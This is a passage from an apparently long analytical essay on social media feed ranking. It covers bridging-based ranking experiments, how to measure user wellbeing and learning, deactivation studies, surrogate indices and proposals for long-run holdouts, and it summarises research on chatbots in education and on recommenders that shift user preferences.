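|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved constructive posts and comments up | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved insults, outrage and the like down | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
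| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced some political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both parties would probably like | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |

Across all five combined, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap on the feeling thermometer shrank by about 1.5 degrees, though that part of the result wasn't quite statistically significant by itself. People's reports of their experience on the platforms, such as whether they had learned something useful or seen something bad for the world, got worse by 0.038 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing, empathy for the other side, support for political violence or knowledge of the news, which didn't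 improve even with the feed that added news.

Stray and colleagues committed to pooling the results of the five feeds before the experiment began, so they couldn't pick whichever feed happened to do best. Pooling also makes small effects easier to detect. But the feeds work in different ways, so the pooled figure only shows that this collection of changes helped on average. The differences between feeds are too small to establish which is best. The experiment also had ten main outcomes, and under a strict correction for that many tests, the decline in reported experience would still be statistically significant but the fall in polarization would not.

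The pooled figures for time need more caution. Use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. The rise on X is about 11%, because participants spent only about three minutes a day there on their computers. All three figures are practically identical to the ones the preprint gives for the two Perspective feeds alone, and the preprint doesn't explain why. A simple average of the five feeds would be a rise of only 0.13 minutes on X. It seems safe to conclude that some of the feeds increased the use of X and one clearly reduced it.

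About 17,000 people installed the extension, but only 9,386 kept it for at least a week and filled in a survey, and 3,739 answered the last survey. People left at similar rates whichever feed they had, so dropout probably didn't cause the difference between the groups. But the results may not apply to people who would remove such an extension within days. Jigsaw helped fund the feeds that used its classifiers, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper.

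The extension worked only in a desktop browser, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. This probably makes the effect on polarization look smaller than it would be if a platform changed everybody's feed everywhere. It also weakens the evidence about time spent, because somebody who got bored with the altered Facebook on a laptop could have switched to a phone without the extension recording it.

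### Whether such small effects matter

A change of 0.027 standard deviations is tiny by any usual standard. Stray and colleagues note for comparison that the thermometer gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so a reduction of 1.5 degrees would reverse about two and a half years of growth. The comparison is correct but makes the effect look a little larger than it is, because the average gap in their sample was 40 degrees and would still be above 38.

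They also compare their result with the 2.1 degrees in the earlier experiment on X, but that figure measures only warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 degrees also includes people cooling towards their own. Measured the same way, the Challenge had a smaller effect.

*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, gives the better reply, which is that a ranking change can last. One-off treatments, such as a conversation or a quiz, reduce polarization by 5.4 degrees on average, but the effect wears off. A platform can apply a new ranking to everyone for as long as it likes. People who become less hostile may then share fewer hostile posts, and politicians and journalists may change what they write.

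These wider effects are plausible, since Polish and Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that its 2018 formula had changed how they campaigned. But nobody has yet measured them for a bridging feed, and some of them could work against its purpose, because if a platform rewards personal stories, people who want attention will use such stories to make their attacks.

The feed that moved constructive posts up and toxic ones down may be worth using even though its benefit was small, because people on it used X more and didn't report a significantly worse experience. Adding news is harder to defend, because it worsened people's experience more than it reduced polarization, at least when both are measured in standard deviations.

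Reducing affective polarization may not do much to protect democracy. Some political scientists find little connection between how people feel about the other party and whether they support undemocratic acts or violence. The Challenge's results fit that view, because feelings improved slightly and support for violence didn't change. People may still be better off if they dislike their neighbours less, but that is a more modest benefit.

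### Bland posts and small minorities

The Community Notes formula doesn't reward blandness as such, though critics worry that bridging would fill feeds with posts that offend nobody. In the invented example, a dull note that both sides rated 0.5 would have an intercept of 0, the same as the purely partisan note. To score well, a note needs approval from both sides, not just a lack of objections. But a note that both sides like fairly well does score higher than one that the left loves and the right finds middling.

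The Challenge offers some support for the worry. The feed built on approval from both parties had the smallest effect on polarization and cut time on X by about 17%. Both this feed and the one that challenged stereotypes inserted posts from accounts that people hadn't chosen to follow, but people on the second feed used X more, so those posts alone may not explain the drop. A post by a Republican criticising his own party is presumably more interesting than one chosen for being acceptable to everyone.

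The objection that bridging favours the majority is partly right. The formula stops the larger of two opposing camps from outvoting the smaller, but it doesn't protect groups outside the main divide. Suppose a country has two parties, each supported by 48% of the population, and a religious minority that makes up the remaining 4%. A joke at the minority's expense that amuses supporters of both parties would get a high bridging score. The formula has only one factor per person, so it captures only the largest split among the raters and counts agreement across that split as agreement by everyone.

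A platform could require approval from more groups, but someone would have to choose the groups, and each extra requirement would exclude more posts. A toxicity classifier might catch the joke, which is a good reason to use one alongside bridging. Neither measure would help a reformer whose cause is still unpopular with both parties, so it seems wiser to make bridging one term in a ranking formula than a condition for being seen at all.

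### Who chooses the measure

Any definition of a hostile post involves political judgement. "Opposition to bipartisanship" was one of the eight attitudes on Piccardi and colleagues' list, and one of the three that best predicted colder feelings towards the other party. But someone can reasonably believe their party should refuse to compromise on slavery, abortion or war. Deciding which facts people judge in a biased way also requires a view about those facts.

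Piccardi and colleagues reply that their intervention was bipartisan, because its effects didn't differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. That is reassuring about readers, but it doesn't settle whether the ranking is fair to the people who write the posts. If one party's politicians posted twice as many hostile messages as the other's, a neutral classifier would reduce that party's reach much more. People would disagree about whether that was fair or censorship, and thermometer readings can't be used to settle the disagreement.

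A stronger reply is that platforms can't avoid favouring some kinds of politics, because ranking by engagement does so too, and nobody voted for that either. But this doesn't give a company the authority to impose its own idea of healthy debate on everyone.

Letting people choose their feed would reduce the problem. Members of the Challenge's team are building GreenEarth, open-source software meant to let users of Bluesky and related apps pick or create feeds like the ones the team tested. People who choose such a feed can't complain that somebody imposed it on them, but the people most hostile to the other side are probably the least likely to choose it.

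## Measuring long-run wellbeing

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found no effect on wellbeing. Feed ranking may matter little to people's wellbeing, or the experiment may have been too small to detect the effect. To find out which, researchers have to define wellbeing and work out how many people they need to measure a change in it.

### Four ideas of wellbeing

People use the word for at least four things.

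- Momentary feeling is how pleasant or unpleasant someone's experience is. Researchers usually ask how often people have recently felt happy, sad or anxious.
- Life satisfaction is a person's own verdict on their life as a whole. A standard scale asks how far people agree with statements such as "I am satisfied with my life".
- A sense of purpose is the feeling that what one does is worthwhile and makes good use of one's abilities.
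- Satisfaction of informed preferences means getting what one would want on reflection.

*(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being* (Docherty and Biega, 2022) treats the first two as parts of one "hedonistic" view and contrasts it with "eudaimonic" views, which are about living well rather than feeling good. It cites a review that found 45 versions of the eudaimonic idea and 63 ways to measure them.

Two feeds can rank differently depending on which of these ideas is used. Suppose a man looks after his father, who has dementia, and spends half an hour on his phone every evening. One feed would show him comedy clips, and the other posts by other carers, with practical advice and some sad stories. The scores are invented and out of 10.

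| | Comedy feed | Carers' feed |
|---|---|---|
| Mood during the evening | 7 | 5 |
| Life satisfaction | 6 | 5 |
| Sense of purpose | 5 | 8 |
| The feed he would choose if he knew all this | | ✓ |

Suppose a platform can show a man who cares for his father either advice for carers or comedy. The advice lowers his life satisfaction because it reminds him how hard the next few years will be. He would still choose it because it makes his father more comfortable, a benefit that no measure of his own state of mind includes. A platform that ranked by mood or life satisfaction would show him comedy, however much data it collected.

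### Why a change in wellbeing is hard to detect

Suppose researchers randomly divide people into two equal groups, change the feed for one of them and later ask everybody the same question. The number of people they need is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here d is the effect size in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

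| Size of effect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 175 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 |
| 0.02 | 39,000 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 |

Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people. Researchers can reduce that number by also surveying everyone beforehand. If the answers before and after have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier answers cuts the number needed by about half.

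A platform with a billion users can find 39,000 people, so it can feasibly compare two whole feeds. It can't feasibly trace the effect to particular posts, for the same reason as with retention. If a ranking change replaces 1,000 posts and raises a person's wellbeing by 0.02 standard deviations in total, detecting one post's average share would take about 39 billion people per group.

The effects are small partly because an app is a small part of a person's life. Docherty and Biega stress that income, housing, health care and discrimination shape how people feel, and a feed changes none of these. Differences in these conditions add noise to the survey answers.

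A feed that keeps someone up late may take months to affect their work or friendships, but a platform can change its ranking hundreds of times a year and can't wait that long to judge each change. People also get used to changes. If a feed becomes more hostile, a user may be upset for a week but report feeling normal three months later, perhaps because they have recovered or perhaps because they now expect less from an evening online.

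A survey may miss the people a change harms most, because they have left the platform. Suppose 2% of users start out one standard deviation below average in wellbeing. A ranking change lowers their wellbeing by another standard deviation, so they delete the app, and nobody else is affected. The true average effect is −0.02 standard deviations. But a survey inside the app reaches only those who stayed, and their average is 0.02 higher than the control group's because the unhappiest users have gone. The platform would record a harm as a benefit of the same size. To avoid this, it has to survey people who have left.

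### What platforms find when they ask

Platforms run user-level surveys, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months, which is too little for most experiments to detect.

Mark Zuckerberg justified Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" formula partly by research on wellbeing. In 2018 the company surveyed 100,000 people to compare users on the new formula with a holdout group kept off it for six months, and it found no difference in general wellbeing. If the two groups were the same size, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.018 standard deviations. If only 10,000 of the people were in the holdout, it had the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations. Either way, this is fairly good evidence that the formula didn't make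 its users much happier or unhappier than the holdout group over those six months. It is much weaker evidence about the formula's effect on everyone, because both groups saw the posts that publishers wrote in response to the formula.

The same limitation may explain two results on satisfaction that seem to conflict. In a 2018 holdout test, the formula raised the number of users reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%, but in other surveys that summer many users felt their feeds had got worse. Both can be true if feeds got worse for everybody, but slightly less so under the new formula.

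Platforms can shift survey answers about specific experiences more easily than answers about general wellbeing. Meta has regularly asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they came across bullying, nudity or misinformation in the past seven days. When Instagram tested hiding the number of likes, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but general wellbeing didn't change. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that "a narrow scope works": it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but found general wellbeing very hard to improve.

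An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If a change harms a tenth of users by 0.2 standard deviations and doesn't affect the rest, the average effect is 0.02, and detecting it takes 39,000 people per group. A platform that knew in advance who the vulnerable tenth were would need only about 400 of them per group. YouTube researchers have worked on a similarly targeted change to the recommender, which aims to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users who see the most of it.

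### Paying people to leave

Researchers can look for a larger effect by having people stop using the platform. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those who left spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported higher wellbeing, by about 0.09 standard deviations. They still used Facebook much less after the payments stopped.

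*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) repeated the idea on a far larger scale before the 2020 presidential election. Meta invited users through their feeds, and everyone in the main sample normally spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off it for only the first week, so both groups knew they were in a study about leaving. Afterwards, participants said how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and the researchers combined the answers into one index.

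| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Improvement in the index (standard deviations) | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Less time on the platform each day | 37 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Less time on all phone apps each day | 9 minutes | About zero |

The Facebook result is statistically solid, but the Instagram result is not significant once the researchers adjust for the many political outcomes they also tested. Together, the changes are equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by 0.27 standard deviations on average, so leaving Facebook had a little over a fifth of that effect. The Facebook effect was slightly smaller than the ordinary dip in mood of 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations around the election.

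The averages may hide differences between groups. Facebook's effect came mainly from people over 35, while women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111. The Instagram result fits a common worry about the app, but the researchers hadn't planned these comparisons, so the comparisons need repeating.

Seven earlier experiments on giving up social media for at least a week had produced a weighted average effect of 0.11. The highest estimate, 0.47, came from a study of 140 people. With 70 people in each group, 0.47 is roughly the smallest effect an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting. Small studies that find a significant effect therefore tend to exaggerate its size, so the election study is a better guide to the true size.

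*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) applies the same method to chatbots. The researchers paid people $40 a week, up to $80, to stop using AI, and paid a control group for a single day. They recruited 625 people to detect an effect of 0.3, five times the effect of leaving Facebook on people's mood. If the true effects are closer to Facebook's, a study of this size would usually miss them and would overstate any it found.

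Participants know they have left Facebook, so some may feel better because they expect to. Meta raised this objection to its own research. School districts suing the company say that in 2020 it studied deactivation with the survey firm Nielsen under the name Project Mercury. People who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), Meta then called off further work and told staff that media coverage had tainted the findings. Fast Company reports that Meta's spokesman Andy Stone implied the study had failed to overcome "expectation effects", though the filing shows that some staff disagreed. The objection is reasonable, but it supports running a more careful study better than it supports stopping. In the election experiment, the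 control group also left for a week, which should reduce the problem without removing it.

Neither of the election-season experiments shows how a platform should rank its feed. Someone who deactivates Facebook loses news of their friends, groups, adverts and arguments all at once. Suppose news of friends adds 0.10 to a person's wellbeing and hostile posts subtract 0.16. Leaving would improve their wellbeing by 0.06, but a feed that kept the news of friends and removed the hostile posts would improve it by 0.16. The order of posts may also hardly matter, and the harm may come from notifications or lost sleep instead.

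People who left Instagram spent all the freed time on other apps, so the experiment compares Instagram with apps such as TikTok and YouTube rather than with time offline. Their friends stayed on Instagram, and the benefit might be much larger if everyone left together, as with the students who wished TikTok didn't exist. The results also call for caution because fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study.

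If a better ranking achieved a third of the benefit of leaving Facebook, the effect would be 0.02, equivalent to 17 people in every 1,000 moving up one step on the happiness question. Across 100 million users, that would be 1.7 million people. This seems well worth having, but most experiments would still report no effect.

### Predicting the long run from the short run

A platform that can't wait a year for an answer can try to predict it. A surrogate is a short-run measurement that stands in for a long-run outcome. In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang explain how to combine several surrogates. For a platform, the method would work like this:

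1. Take past users for whom the company has records of both their first two weeks and the following year.
2. Fit a model that predicts the long-run outcome from the short-run measurements. The model's prediction for a person is that person's surrogate index.
3. Run the new experiment for two weeks and calculate the index for everybody in it.
4. Subtract the control group's average index from the other group's. The difference is the estimated long-run effect.

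The economists tested this on a job-training programme in California. They found that employment records from the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

The method assumes that the treatment affects the long-run outcome only through the short-run measurements, so that among people with the same measurements, the long-run outcome does not depend on which group they were in. It also assumes that the relationship between the measurements and the long-run outcome in the old data still holds for the people in the new experiment.

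Suppose that, in a platform's past data, each extra day of use in the first fortnight goes with a 3-point higher chance of still using the app a year later. The platform starts sending more notifications, and the average user is active on nine days instead of eight. An index based on active days predicts a 3-point gain. But the notifications also irritate people, which drives away 5 in every 100 users over the year. The true effect is a 2-point loss, which the index misses because the irritation doesn't show up in the number of active days. The same problem has arisen in medicine, where a trial in the late 1980s found that drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats in heart attack survivors increased deaths.

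A company can at least check whether its index predicts retention, because it eventually sees who came back. In 2023, Vickie Zhang and colleagues checked this using 200 past experiments at Netflix. They used 14 days of data to predict each change's effect on the same measure at 63 days, and their conclusions matched those from the real 63-day results about 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but 63 days is much less than a year, and agreement is easier when many of the experiments find no effect. The index also missed between a fifth and about a third of the changes that the 63-day results would have supported launching, depending on how the researchers built it.

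How often people visit a platform is an unreliable measure of their wellbeing, because they may keep using an app out of habit or because their friends are there. In the deactivation experiments, people's visits fell sharply and their mood improved, so a wellbeing index based on frequent visits would have fallen as their mood rose.

Building an index from wellbeing surveys would be better, but the index could reflect correlation rather than causation. Suppose lonely people use an app more because they are lonely. An index fitted to past data will link heavy use to future loneliness. If the platform then adds a feature that helps people arrange to meet, and they use the app more as a result, the index will predict that they will become lonelier. When Allcott and colleagues compared their experimental results with estimates based on correlations in the same data, those estimates were off in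 unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

A platform could reduce this problem by fitting the index to experiments that changed people's wellbeing, but few such experiments exist. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, one platform suggested asking people about their last session, as a middle step between questions about single posts and questions about their lives. A long holdout could test whether those answers predict wellbeing a year later.

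### Making platforms publish long-run results

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), from a working group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, contains the most detailed proposal for such holdouts. It calls for platforms to measure "long-term value to users", meaning how well a feed serves people's considered, forward-looking aspirations. This is closest to the satisfaction of informed preferences, so a platform could score well on it without making anyone feel happier.

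Under the proposal, a platform would start a new holdout every year, run it for at least 12 months and publish how the group compared with everybody else on retention, surveys about people's experience, and broader harms or benefits such as wellbeing. Changes meant only to prevent immediate harm, such as the promotion of eating disorders, would also reach the holdout. The holdout would include extra people from groups at particular risk, such as minors and the heaviest 1% of users.

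The independent audits matter because a company could easily rig a holdout. If engineers stop retraining the models that serve the holdout group, its recommendations get steadily worse, which makes the year's changes look better than they are.

The holdout also has to be large. If 2% of people answer a wellbeing survey, a platform that wants 39,000 answers has to put about two million users in the holdout. Facebook could do that easily, but an app with ten million users would have to withhold a year's improvements from a fifth of them. Smaller companies would do better to ask about specific experiences, where effects are larger.

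A more basic weakness is that the holdout only compares this year's product with last year's. If a feed lowers its users' mood by 0.06 standard deviations in January and still does so in December, the published effect will be zero. A platform could fix this by also paying a small random group to stay away for several weeks each year, as Meta did in 2020. That would roughly measure how using the product affects wellbeing compared with not using it, and the holdout would still track whether the product is getting better or worse.

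The proposal also lets each platform choose how to measure long-term value, and lists daily active use as one option. A company could therefore comply by announcing that it measures value by how often people come back. Moehring and colleagues hope that publication will shame companies into doing better, and they suggest that regulators check the claims with independent surveys across platforms. Britain and Australia already run regular surveys about people's experiences online. Outside surveys can also ask about regret. In a 2024 Harris Poll, almost half of Generation Z users wished TikTok, X and Snapchat had never been invented, and far fewer said so of YouTube or Netflix. Retention doesn't measure this kind of regret, though wishing an app had never been invented is different from regretting one's own use of it.

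Parts of the proposal have precedents. Meta and Twitter have published results from holdouts that ran for years, in which Meta showed some users no adverts and Twitter gave some users no personalised feed. Minnesota has passed a law requiring platforms to disclose product experiments on more than 1,000 users, along with any negative effects. But by late 2026 no large platform appears to have published a year-long holdout that measured wellbeing and had an outside audit. Facebook's 2018 survey of 100,000 people came fairly close, but the public knows about it only from leaked documents.

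## Measuring intellectual growth

A feed that aims to develop people's minds is harder to evaluate than one that aims to satisfy them. Facebook could ask 100,000 people how they felt and take the answers more or less at face value, because people usually know how they feel. They are much worse at knowing how much they have learned.

### Four things that could grow

Suppose a woman spends a year watching videos about the history of medicine. She might change in four ways.

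- **Knowledge:** she can explain why surgeons began washing their hands.
- **Reasoning:** she notices when a news story about a new drug doesn't mention a control group.
- **Curiosity:** she borrows a book about cholera that no feed recommended.
- **Values:** she cares more than she used to about whether a good story is true.

These changes don't have to go together. Someone can memorise hundreds of facts and use them only to defend what they already believed.

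Knowledge is the easiest part of intellectual growth to measure, because a quiz can test it. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, for example, measured what people knew about the news and found no improvement. Other tests measure reasoning, for example by asking whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but people can get better at such puzzles without reasoning better about their own affairs.

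Psychologists measure curiosity with questionnaires that ask, for example, how much people enjoy thinking hard about a problem. It's easy to give a flattering answer. A platform could instead count how often people tap "read more", but clickbait also works by making people curious, so this would be another measure of engagement.

Questionnaires can also detect a change in somebody's values. They can't show whether the change was an improvement.

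### Feeling that one has learned

The best-known evidence that people misjudge their own learning comes from physics courses at Harvard. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, 2019) randomly divided 149 students into two groups for two classes. In the first class, one group heard a polished lecture in which the instructor solved the example problems, while the other tried the same problems in small teams before seeing the same solutions. The groups swapped methods for the second class. After each class, students said how much they felt they had learned and then took a short test written by somebody who hadn't seen the teaching materials.

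Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active classes than after lectures, but rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. In interviews, 16 of 17 found the lectures more enjoyable and easier to follow. Deslauriers and colleagues think a fluent explanation makes people overestimate what they have understood, and that students take the struggle of solving a problem as a sign that they aren't learning.

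The design is strong because every student experienced both methods and both instructors taught both ways. But the test came straight after class, so it doesn't show how much students remembered a month later.

Other studies disagree about whether students feel they learn more in active classes. In a larger survey, *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. The medical students in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* felt they learned more from the active session. They had already completed a degree and a year of medical school, which may have made them better judges of their own learning. People scrolling through a feed are beginners in most of the subjects it shows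 them, so they are probably more like the Harvard students.

If a video platform asked viewers "Did you learn something from this?" and ranked videos by their answers, it would tend to promote smooth explanations over videos that pause to give them a problem to solve.

### Practising with a chatbot

Doing well during practice can be just as misleading. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without help.

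The researchers assigned about 50 classes to one of three kinds of practice. One group had only their textbook and notes, another also had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third had a version with safeguards. This version was given the correct solution and common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints instead of answers. The scores below combine the textbook group's averages with the effects estimated in the preprint, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

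| | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Chatbot with safeguards | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% better than the textbook group in practice and 17% worse in the exam. When the chatbot had safeguards, practice scores more than doubled and the exam loss was largely prevented, but pupils did no better in the exam than the textbook group.

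Pupils who used the ordinary chatbot probably learned less because they asked it for answers and skipped the thinking that would have taught them something. The chatbot could also have taught them wrong methods, since it got the practice problems right only about half the time, but this explanation is less likely. Bastani and colleagues compared problems on which it often made mistakes with problems on which it rarely did, and found that its mistakes badly hurt practice scores but had much less effect on the matching exam questions.

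The pupils with the ordinary chatbot didn't realise they had learned less than the others, and those with the safeguarded version wrongly thought they had done significantly better in the exam.

### What later studies found

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a smaller loss among adults who practised fractions with GPT-5 and then worked without it. In the first experiment, they solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for people who never had the chatbot. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few practice problems, which removed more weak performers from the group without AI. When they corrected this in a second experiment, the figures were 71% and 77%. People who had mostly asked for answers did worst, at 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. That comparison is only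 suggestive, because people chose how to use the chatbot.

Evidence from ordinary schoolwork supports the same conclusion. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, studied records from ALEKS, an online mathematics programme. According to FutureEd, students' scores on certain word problems in supervised tests fell from about 80% to about 60% after ChatGPT's release, while their unsupervised scores on the same kind of problem rose. Supervised scores on graphing problems, which were harder to hand to a chatbot, didn't fall, so a general decline in mathematics is an unlikely explanation. Several of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, which sells ALEKS. A study of 26,811 Chinese pupils found that homework scores rose and exam results fell with AI use, although the pupils weren't randomly assigned to use it (Rogelberg, 2026, *Study finds AI boosted homework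 scores 18%—then tanked exam results 20%*).

Other experiments found that ordinary chatbots help. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Those allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the rest on a test without AI straight afterwards. A week later they were still 0.21 ahead, though this wasn't quite statistically significant. Excluding students who admitted breaking the rules in the first test reduces the immediate gain to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules in the second test. Contractor and Reyes also calculate an average gain of 0.19 across 14 other studies of AI and learning.

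The results conflict less than they seem to. The Turkish pupils were learning to solve problems, so a chatbot that solved the problems for them left them without practice. The American students were learning about a topic, and most of them asked the chatbot to explain things. A chatbot seems to harm learning when it replaces the effort that teaches the skill, and to help when it makes that effort more productive.

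Safeguards don't always help, either. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) expected students to learn more if they had to read a textbook for ten minutes before using an AI tutor. Students who had the tutor from the start scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than students without AI, while those who had to read first showed no significant gain. The difference between the two tutor groups could be due to chance.

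The table compares each method with its alternative in the same experiment.

| Method | During the lesson | Felt learning | Test without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active physics class | Less enjoyable | Lower | Higher |
| Ordinary chatbot, Turkish pupils | Better practice scores | About the same | Lower |
| Safeguarded chatbot, Turkish pupils | Better practice scores | Higher | About the same |
| Ordinary chatbot, American students | Better essays | About the same | Higher |

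Neither quick measure reliably predicts even whether the test score will go up or down. A platform that wanted a surrogate for learning would have to check it against real tests, probably separately for each kind of lesson.

### A tutor can set a test, but a feed has no syllabus

A company that sells tutoring can run such tests. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and judged the tutors by how much their students' scores rose. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reported a trial with 165 British secondary-school pupils in which an AI tutor did at least as well as human tutors, though a person reviewed each of the AI tutor's messages before the pupil saw it.

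A test score is still a proxy. A tutor that learned to maximise GRE scores might teach exam tricks that are useless elsewhere. But at least the student and the company agree on what the student is trying to learn.

On an open feed, one person learns to repair bicycles while another learns about the Ottoman Empire. Suppose there are 50 such subjects, and each person's feed raises their score in just one of them by 0.3 standard deviations. If everybody took a test in their own subject, an experiment would need about 175 people per group to detect the improvement. With one general test covering all 50 subjects equally, it would need about 137,000 per group to detect the same learning, because most of the test would be about things the person never watched. This assumes that scores in any two subjects have a correlation of 0.3.

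Much of the benefit also appears where the platform can't observe it, such as when somebody fixes a puncture or questions a doctor's advice. Most people don't want to take a test when they open an app, so those who agree to one may be unusually keen to learn.

### When the feed changes the standard

Growth in values raises a problem that better tests wouldn't solve, because a user's standards may have changed by the time they rate the feed. The philosopher L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses experiences that teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Her main example is having a child. She also imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire, when everyone who has accepted says they love it. Their reports aren't enough to decide whether to accept, because becoming a vampire changes what a person enjoys.

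Paul suggests that people facing such a choice ask whether they want to discover who they would become. That makes sense for a decision made once and deliberately, but a feed changes people gradually, without offering them that choice. The change is also usually milder, and people can often foresee part of it, as when someone expects a French course to make them like French films.

Here are some invented ratings, out of 10, that one person might give to a year of three different feeds.

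| Feed | By their standards at the start | By their standards at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity gossip | 7 | 8 |
| Science | 4 | 8 |
| Conspiracy theories | 2 | 9 |

If the platform chooses a feed using the ratings people give at the end, it will pick the one that is best at persuading people of its views. It could use the standards people start with instead, but then it would never show this person science.

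An early attempt to handle this in software was *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Micah Carroll and colleagues. Their method has four steps:

1. Use records of people's behaviour to model how their preferences change in response to what they see.
2. Predict how a new recommender would change those preferences, before any real user sees it.
3. Compare the result with "safe shifts", such as keeping the preferences people started with, or developing the ones they would have had if the recommendations were random.
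4. Penalise the recommender for moving people far from these.

In simulations, penalised recommenders stayed significantly closer to the safe shifts. Carroll and colleagues hope the method will work on real data, but they point out that nobody can observe a person's preferences directly to check the model.

This is a sensible protection against manipulation, but it would also penalise a lot of growth. Someone who came to love science only because a feed introduced them to it has moved away from both baselines. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) addresses the wider problem by comparing eight ways to define what an AI system should aim for when it can change what people want. It finds that each either risks influence that people wouldn't want or is too cautious.

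It may help to look at how someone's values changed as well as what they are now. A viewer who started to care about accuracy after catching a favourite channel in a lie can give a reason for the change, and would probably stand by it after learning how the feed had influenced them. Someone who changed only because they saw the same claim 500 times might not. A platform could explain the influence to a sample of users and ask whether they still endorse their new values. This test isn't decisive, because a committed conspiracy theorist would also endorse theirs and give plenty of reasons.

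### Who decides what counts as growth

Schools choose what pupils should learn, but usually through a published curriculum that parents and voters can challenge. A social media company has no comparable authority over adults. Few people would object if it counted better arithmetic as growth, but many would if it counted becoming more or less religious. The worry about paternalism is strongest in cases like this, because the company would be choosing people's values as well as the posts they see.

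Users could set the aim themselves. Someone who asks for a feed that teaches them enough statistics to read a medical study has chosen their own standard, and it is specific enough to test.

This works less well for people who can't yet say what they want. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard discusses students who take a music class because they hope to come to love music they don't yet appreciate. They have an aim, but they understand it only partly until they have made some progress. A feed could accept a vague aim like this if the user could revise it later. People who set no aim at all are harder to help, and they are probably the majority, given how few people use the controls platforms already offer.

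Users might also abandon a demanding feed because it feels as if it isn't working. Explaining why it feels that way may help. Deslauriers and colleagues showed their experiment's results to the 17 students they interviewed, and 14 said that seeing them would affect how they studied, though nobody checked whether it did.

Self-chosen aims would also make growth easier to measure. A platform could ask volunteers to name two subjects they want to learn, pick one at random to cover in the first month, and then test them on both, so that each person serves as their own comparison. About 120 people would be enough to detect a gain of 0.3 standard deviations, assuming the same correlation of 0.3 between subjects, even if they all chose different subjects. This would measure only knowledge and skills, and only among people keen enough to volunteer, but the platform wouldn't have to decide what anyone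 ought to learn.

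## Whether a system that can be optimised for a target can be steered off it

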